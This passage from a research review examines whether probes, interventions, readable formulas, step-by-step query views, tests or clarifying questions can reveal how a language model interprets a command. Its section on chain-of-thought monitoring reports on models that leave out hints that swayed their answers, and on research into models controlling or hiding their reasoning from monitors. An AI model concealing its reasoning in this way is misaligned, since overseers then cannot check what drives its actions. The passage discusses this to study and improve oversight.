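Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the response. They used the models' answers and the similarity of hidden states, not interventions, to infer that the grid representations were largely inert. The grid was also less clear in the hidden states for the rule's examples, so part of the problem may be that the information did not reach where the model had to use it. In either case, a probe might correctly recover a user's folder structure from a model that then puts the report in the wrong folder.

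### Removing grammar from a network

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used interventions to study the kind of structural test that networks failed in the COGS and SLOG benchmarks. They trained small transformers on sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested them on sentences in which such phrases modified subjects or recipients ("the girl" in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"). One set of networks translated the sentences into Japanese, and another turned them into logical forms.

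Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better on the new structures. They switched off some of the network's values and left the others unchanged, keeping about 50% to 70% in most layers.

| Task | Recipients, whole network | Recipients, subnetwork | Subjects, whole network | Subjects, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Japanese | 47.0% | 91.4% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
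| Logical forms | 55.3% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The search used some sentences with the new structures to decide what to switch off, so the subnetworks were selected using examples that the original networks did not have. The scores show that the trained networks contained useful parts, but not that those parts could have been found without such examples.

Next, the researchers removed grammatical information from the hidden states, layer by layer, so that no linear probe could detect it. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Accuracy in translating individual words fell by less than 7 percentage points, so the removal did little general damage.

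If the subnetwork had a compositional solution, removing only the information about modified recipients should also have reduced accuracy on those sentences to zero. Accuracy fell, but by much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork relied partly on grammar and partly on some other method, which it learned early in training. An inspector who found the grammatical information with a probe would have missed the other method.

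Removing information about modified direct objects considerably improved accuracy on modified subjects, especially for logical forms. This fits the earlier evidence from SLOG that networks learn to attach modifying phrases to the noun after the verb. Adding relative clauses about recipients and direct objects to the training data raised accuracy on modified recipients by about 40 percentage points, which agrees with Moisio and colleagues' finding that more varied phrases help.

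### Answers with and without an intermediate step

A model can also reach the right answer without working out the parts first. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish. For example, "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". The prompt contained ten examples of inputs and final answers.

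The logit lens can be used to look for the intermediate word in a model's computation. It takes the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into scores for possible next words, and applies it to earlier layers. When a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers before the translation did. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, there was no detectable trace of the director.

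Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Direct processing was more common on tasks where a single fixed shift in the model's word representations led from inputs to answers. Tasks varied in how strongly the intermediate result appeared, and how well such a shift worked accounted for 65% of that variation. The kind of processing was only weakly related to accuracy.

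The researchers supported this distinction with an intervention. They took a hidden state from a run in which the model translated the opposite of a different word into German, and copied it into the Spanish run. This made the Spanish translation of that opposite more likely, which shows that the model used the intermediate word. The effects were clearest for these translation tasks and generally weaker in examples that the model processed directly.

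For the command "Show the weather in the capital of the country where Taq Kasra stands", an inspector might want to check that the model identified Iraq before Baghdad. If the model went directly from the landmark to the capital, there would be no intermediate step to check. For "E-mail the author of the newest report", the model is less likely to have memorised the answer, so it may have to identify the report first and then its author. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test commands of this kind.

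### Keeping track of what belongs together

To carry out "Copy Report 1 to Folder 2 and Report 2 to Folder 1", a system has to keep track of which report goes with which folder. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models mark two things that belong together with the same abstract tag, or binding ID. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the hidden state mainly encodes the order in which a text mentions things, and that this part affects which of them the model treats as belonging together.

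Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed an intervention that separates three ways of retrieving a pair. The original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the hidden state at the end of the second text into the run on the original. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

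| What the copied state contains | New answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, which is second | jam |
| The name in the question, which is Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself, which is pie | pie |

All three mechanisms contributed in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the text contained 20 pairs, position was the main mechanism near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in one Gemma model, and many other answers came from nearby pairs. A simple model combining the three mechanisms matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement.

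Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied questions about short statements, so their findings would need to be tested on commands. If commands work the same way, a model given a long list of reports and destinations would be most likely to make mistakes in the middle of the list, where it might send a report to an adjacent report's folder.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when such mechanisms develop by training small networks on patterns such as "dog cat cat". The network had to complete a new pair of words by the same rule. To test whether the network represented the rule abstractly, they replaced the rule's average effect on the hidden state with that of the opposite rule. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the opposite rule's answer.

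One experiment varied the share of words that always had the same role during training. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, although all the networks were almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the familiar kind. The networks with low flip rates could use each word's identity as a shortcut, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them from networks that had learned the rule.

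A binding task gave a similar result, with the flip rate falling from 100% to 44%. Networks without attention also reached 100% when the data were varied enough. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the architecture.

### Can any method recover the reading of a command?

None of these methods can yet recover how a general-purpose model interprets an ordinary command. The closest is the propositional probe in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025). Given a text stating that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probe aims to recover the formulas WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first finds the names and occupations in the hidden states, then pairs them using the model's internal binding of names to occupations.

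The probes were trained on simple sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues tested cases where a model's answers contradicted the text, for example because of hidden instructions or gender bias, and the recovered formulas still matched the text. An inspector can therefore use the formulas to see what the model took from the text, but they may not show what the model will do.

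The method also works only with a fixed list of relations and properties. Ordinary commands can use any relation, and the folder command also needs quantifiers. Recovering Copy(report, folder) would not distinguish the command's two readings, because they differ only in scope. None of the studies above measured scope.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes a search for small groups of neurons that indicate when a question is underspecified. A system could use such a signal to decide when to ask the user what a command means, but the signal would not show how the model had interpreted the command.

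*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a more flexible approach by training a language model to answer questions in plain language about another model's hidden states. An inspector could ask, "Will every folder get the same report?" But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such a model may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and base its answer on that text. For the folder command, it would then give its own reading of the sentence instead of the other model's.

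The model's interpretation of an instruction may not be stored in one place, either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B processed texts about objects in boxes, probes did not find a consistent record of the overall situation in the last word's hidden state. A model might likewise work out each folder's report only when it gets to that folder.

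Timing limits what a probe can find. A model given the same text computes essentially the same hidden states each time, and runs differ because it picks its output words at random. If the model gives the folders the same report in some runs and different reports in others, the hidden states for the command don't determine which will happen. A probe of those states could at best estimate the probability of each result. To learn the result of a particular run, the inspector would have to keep measuring as the model wrote its plan or called its file tools.

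Researchers could still test whether a model represents scope. They could record hidden states for the two unambiguous versions of the folder command and add the difference between them to the hidden states in runs of the original. If the model uses this difference, then under the access rules described earlier it should stop or ask when shifted toward the same-report reading, and copy permitted reports when shifted toward the any-report reading. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with other verbs and nouns, such as "Send an invoice to every client", to rule out a signal specific to reports and folders.

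## Whether people can catch a wrong reading

Researchers can't yet recover a model's reading of an ordinary command from its internal states. Users therefore have to check what the system shows them, which may be a formula, a plan in words or the model's written reasoning. Suppose a user wants the same report in every folder, but the system interprets the command as allowing a different report in each. The user can stop it in time only if the display shows the reading the system will act on and the user notices that it is wrong.

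### Does the system act on what it displays?

If a program executes the displayed formula, the display accurately shows what the program computes. Faithful CoT, a method described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), applies the same idea to reasoning. A language model translates a question into code, and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

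A plan in words has no such guarantee, and neither does a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Researchers often test chains of thought by having a model answer a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, with the other models in between. The earlier team that designed the six kinds of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

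These rates are only approximate. When Young scored the same 10,276 runs with three automatic methods, the results spanned 12.9 percentage points. Someone who reads only the final answer will also miss most of the acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

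Commands also come with hints, such as file names. If Report 3 has "FINAL" in its name, a system might copy it to every folder because of that, but cite the wording of the command as its reason. The user would learn what the system planned to do but not why, so they could not predict what it would do with differently named files.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model can also mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. A more direct test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Young cites a study that did this by cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. For the folder command, a tester could change "the same report" to "a different report" in the model's plan and check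 whether different files end up in the folders.

Readers can't reliably tell which parts of a chain of thought matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how important each step was and tested whether this could be predicted from the text alone. The predictions were reasonably good when the final answer was wrong, but hardly worked at all when it was right. So a clear sentence in the chain of thought about the scope of "a report" may have had little effect on what the system did.

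### Will written reasoning stay informative?

Chains of thought can be useful even when they are incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that checking them for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. But the company's more recent research suggests that this advantage will shrink.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative, one of which is solving problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that can decide the scope of "a report" this way may not write down which reading it chose.

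The other ability is controlling what the chain of thought looks like. A model that could do this easily might also be able to hide its reasoning from someone checking it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measured this ability by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. No frontier model tested complied more than 15.4% of the time.

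The November study found that models whose base models had lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Developers try to lower perplexity to make models more capable, so they may unintentionally make chains of thought less informative. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and calls on all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

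Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But in the March study, reinforcement learning reduced one small model's control more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

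Developers may be able to counteract this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a system puts the same report in every folder in half of its runs. If its plan always correctly says whether it will do this, the plan provides 1 bit of information. If the plan is always "I will copy a report to every folder", it provides none.

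Mutual information alone doesn't guarantee honesty, because a plan that always stated the opposite of what the system did would also provide 1 bit. But Bakker and Anwar report that training also made the reasoning more consistent with the output. They tested the training on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed them, and it helped all three.

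### Judging rules in temporal logic

A faithful formula is useful only if the person checking it can see what it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable to people. None had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment to test it.

They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measurements to the operators for "always" and "eventually". G[0,30](x < 5), for example, means that x stays below 5 for the first 30 seconds. With F instead of G, x only has to be below 5 at some point in that time.

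In the experiment, 62 adults saw starting positions for a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules for the blue team. The blue players had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins the game.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plans follow the rules but lose.

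Each participant judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for every correct answer. On average, they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%. But half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who always chose the first answer would have got about 50% right, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to approve the rules, so most of their answers were right when the rules guaranteed a win and wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

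Users can make the same mistake with the folder command. A user who wants the same report in every folder might read the any-report formula, imagine Report 1 in all four folders, and approve the formula because it allows that outcome. But the formula also allows 78 outcomes in which the folders hold a mixture of reports, and the user has to think of one of these to notice the error.

Presenting the rules differently did not significantly improve accuracy. Across the cases, the rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and participants learned to read all three formats beforehand. They preferred the text but did not score significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors with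 longer formulas.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. An organisation therefore couldn't catch many errors by getting a second opinion only when its inspectors felt unsure.

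People with more knowledge of formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.279). Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, which found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In another study, students on a specification course recognised 89% of the symbols, but correctly interpreted logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%.

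Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from a study in which students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, though they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The studies are not directly comparable, because these participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Judging one sequence is also simpler than judging every plan that a set of rules allows.

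### Following a database query step by step

Database queries can be easier to check because a system can run them in stages and display what each stage does. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that explains a query as a series of steps in ordinary language. Clicking a step shows its intermediate result from the full database, and pointing to a column name highlights that column in the data. Users can also rewrite a wrong step, and the system then changes the matching part of the query.

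A user who makes the earlier request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" might want all the horror films but only the thrillers with that budget. If the query applies the limit to both genres, a step-by-step display might first list every film in the two genres and then remove those with other budgets. The user could see a cheap horror film disappear at the second step, whereas the final result would just omit it.

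Tian and colleagues tested SQLucid in two studies with a total of 38 people. In the larger study, 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid. They completed 67% correctly with DIY, which shows the steps on a small sample of the data, and 56% with MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions. On average, they rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 with SQLucid, 5.3 with DIY, and 3.8 with MISP.

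In a separate experiment with 100 tasks, accuracy rose from 49% without interaction to 89% with SQLucid. The user who reached 89% already knew the interface, so that figure is closer to what the method can achieve than to what a new user should expect.

More detailed explanations don't always help people spot errors. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, asked 97 people with no background in programming to judge whether a model had translated questions into queries correctly. Each person judged 30 queries with one of three levels of explanation:

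| Level | What participants saw | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's confidence | Tended to reject more queries |
| Medium | Which words in the question influenced the query | Improved with practice |
| High | The influential words and the query's steps | Tended to accept more queries and took longer |

The level of detail in the explanations had no obvious effect on how often people told correct queries from incorrect ones. Rai and colleagues think that the detailed explanations led people to accept more queries, and that participants without programming experience couldn't make full use of the information.

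SQLucid's explanations also had steps, but its users could edit them and see the new result, whereas Rai and colleagues asked people to judge a fixed query. The studies also used different queries and measures, so it is unclear how much of SQLucid's advantage comes from helping people notice errors and how much from helping people fix them.

Knowing the query language doesn't guarantee that people will check queries well either. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared two groups of ten people who all knew SQL, the standard query language. One group wrote queries by hand, and the other used a system based on GPT-4o and could edit its queries. The GPT-4o group was 31% faster per query but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the group that wrote queries by hand.

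This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it falls to 14 percentage points without one session in which the system kept timing out. Newer models would probably also write better queries. Still, most wrong answers came from queries that ran normally, so nothing alerted the user to the mistake. Participants' positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict whether their answers were right. The two groups gave about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the system and 4.2 without it.

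Ipeirotis and Zheng also describe a study by Ning and colleagues, who gave people three tools for repairing queries, including a step-by-step view. None of the tools made people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the generated query directly. Participants liked the step-by-step view best, so, as in the STL experiment, they preferred a format that did not measurably improve their performance.

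### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may find a concrete result easier to judge than the rule that produced it. TiCoder, a system for writing software with a language model, is built around this idea. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, explains how it works:

1. The model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with possible tests. A test pairs an input with an output.
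2. The system gives priority to inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs.
3. The user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef" to each test, depending on whether the output is right.
4. The system runs the candidates on the approved tests and discards those that fail.

In one example, a user asks a system to find the shared elements of two lists. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidate programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], the system can discard every candidate that keeps duplicates. The lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] would not have revealed this difference, because both kinds of candidate return [2, 3].

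In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also reported a lower mental workload with TiCoder, and most preferred to use it. Developers can rerun the approved tests whenever the code changes. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain could be different on larger programs. It also doesn't show that developers are better at checking than the people in the STL experiment, who had a different task and most of whom had no training.

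The same method can distinguish between readings of the folder command. Suppose the candidates are the any-report reading, the same-report reading, and a reading on which the user has Report 3 in mind. The table shows which outcomes each would allow.

| Outcome | Any report | Same report | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 3 in every folder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Report 1 in every folder | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
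| Report 1 in Folders 1 and 2, Report 2 in Folders 3 and 4 | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Asking about the outcome in the first row wouldn't help, because all three readings allow it. If the user accepts the mixture in the last row, only the any-report reading is left. If the user rejects it, asking about Report 1 in every folder separates the other two. Two questions are always enough to tell these three readings apart.

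The wording of the question matters because the any-report reading allows 81 outcomes. If the system asked "Is this the right result?", a user might reject an acceptable mixture because it isn't the only one. Asking "Would this result be acceptable?" avoids this problem.

If the any-report and same-report programs both pick the first report on the list, the system again needs access rules to make their results differ. These would work:

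- Report 1 can't go in Folder 4.
- Report 2 can't go in Folder 1.
- Report 3 can't go in Folder 2.

If both programs follow the rules, the any-report program puts Report 1 in the first three folders and Report 2 in the fourth. The same-report program stops, because no report can go in every folder. The user can choose between two visibly different results.

The method can't expose a misreading that all the candidates share. If a model writes ten programs that all use the any-report reading, no input will reveal the alternative. This could easily happen with scope, because models identified it as a source of ambiguity much less often than people did in the experiments on explaining ambiguous questions.

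### How good is a specification?

Tests cover only particular inputs, but a specification can also state general conditions that a program's output must meet. A user or another program can check these conditions before relying on them. Lahiri calls translating what a user wants into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and measures the quality of a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it doesn't reject correct results, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect ones.

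Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the task of finding the common elements of two lists, a and b. It has two conditions:

- If x is in the result, then x is in both a and b.
- The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But an empty list always satisfies it, because there are no elements to break either condition. Changing "if" in the first condition to "if and only if" fixes this, since every element found in both lists then has to appear in the result.

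To measure completeness, a program can start from a correct result, change it in various ways and count how many of the altered results the specification rejects. If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]:

| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], correct | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
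| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this example. The original rejects two of the four wrong results, so its completeness is 50%, and the corrected one rejects all four. In the full evaluation, automatic checks of this kind found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

An incomplete specification can still be useful. Conditions that language models wrote from descriptions of code caught one in eight real bugs collected from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

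These scores depend on someone knowing which results are correct. The second condition in the example forbids duplicates, which is right for a user who rejects [2, 2] but makes the specification unsound for a user who wants to keep duplicates.

The folder command illustrates the dependence. If all four folders contain Report 1, replacing it in one folder with either of the other two reports gives 4 × 2 = 8 altered outcomes. All eight satisfy the any-report formula but not the same-report formula.

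If the user wants the same report everywhere, the altered outcomes are mistakes, so the any-report formula has a completeness of 0% and the same-report formula 100%. If any report is acceptable, the altered outcomes are correct, and the same-report formula is unsound because it rejects them. The formulas give identical results in both cases, so a program can't use those results to determine which formula is better. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, and that systems should therefore get as much information as possible from each question they ask.

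### Asking before translating

A system can also ask about a command before it writes a formula. For the folder command, asking "Should every folder get the same report?" is enough to settle the scope. The user then chooses between readings instead of approving one. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people several temporal logic specifications and asking which is valid, because this might avoid the tendency to approve.

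*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asks such questions before translating requirements into STL. It first checks for vagueness, where a requirement leaves out information, and asks for missing times, numbers or conditions until a trained detector finds no more gaps. A second detector then checks for ambiguity, where a requirement has more than one plausible interpretation. If it finds an ambiguity, the system writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into ordinary language and compares them with the original requirement to decide what to ask.

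The two detectors were right 90.9% of the time on average. In a human evaluation, the system clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements, and over 93% of its questions were effective. On two existing benchmarks, its formulas were about 13 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier system.

The distinction between vagueness and ambiguity helps in deciding what not to ask. The any-report reading doesn't specify which report goes in which folder, but a user who doesn't care would find four questions about this annoying. Filling every gap makes more sense in STL, where a formula often needs an exact number or time. Questions can also cause errors. In Ning and colleagues' study of database queries, the dialogue-based tool often introduced new mistakes, and participants liked it least.

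Even good answers don't guarantee a correct formula. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a requirement states that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

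F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The formula doesn't match either answer. It requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5, and it counts the 30 seconds from the start of the recording. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula still restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds. The system could expose the error by showing the user a recording in which x₂ stays at 0.4 for 30 seconds and then rises steadily. This recording would satisfy the formula, but the user would see that x₂ never decreased.
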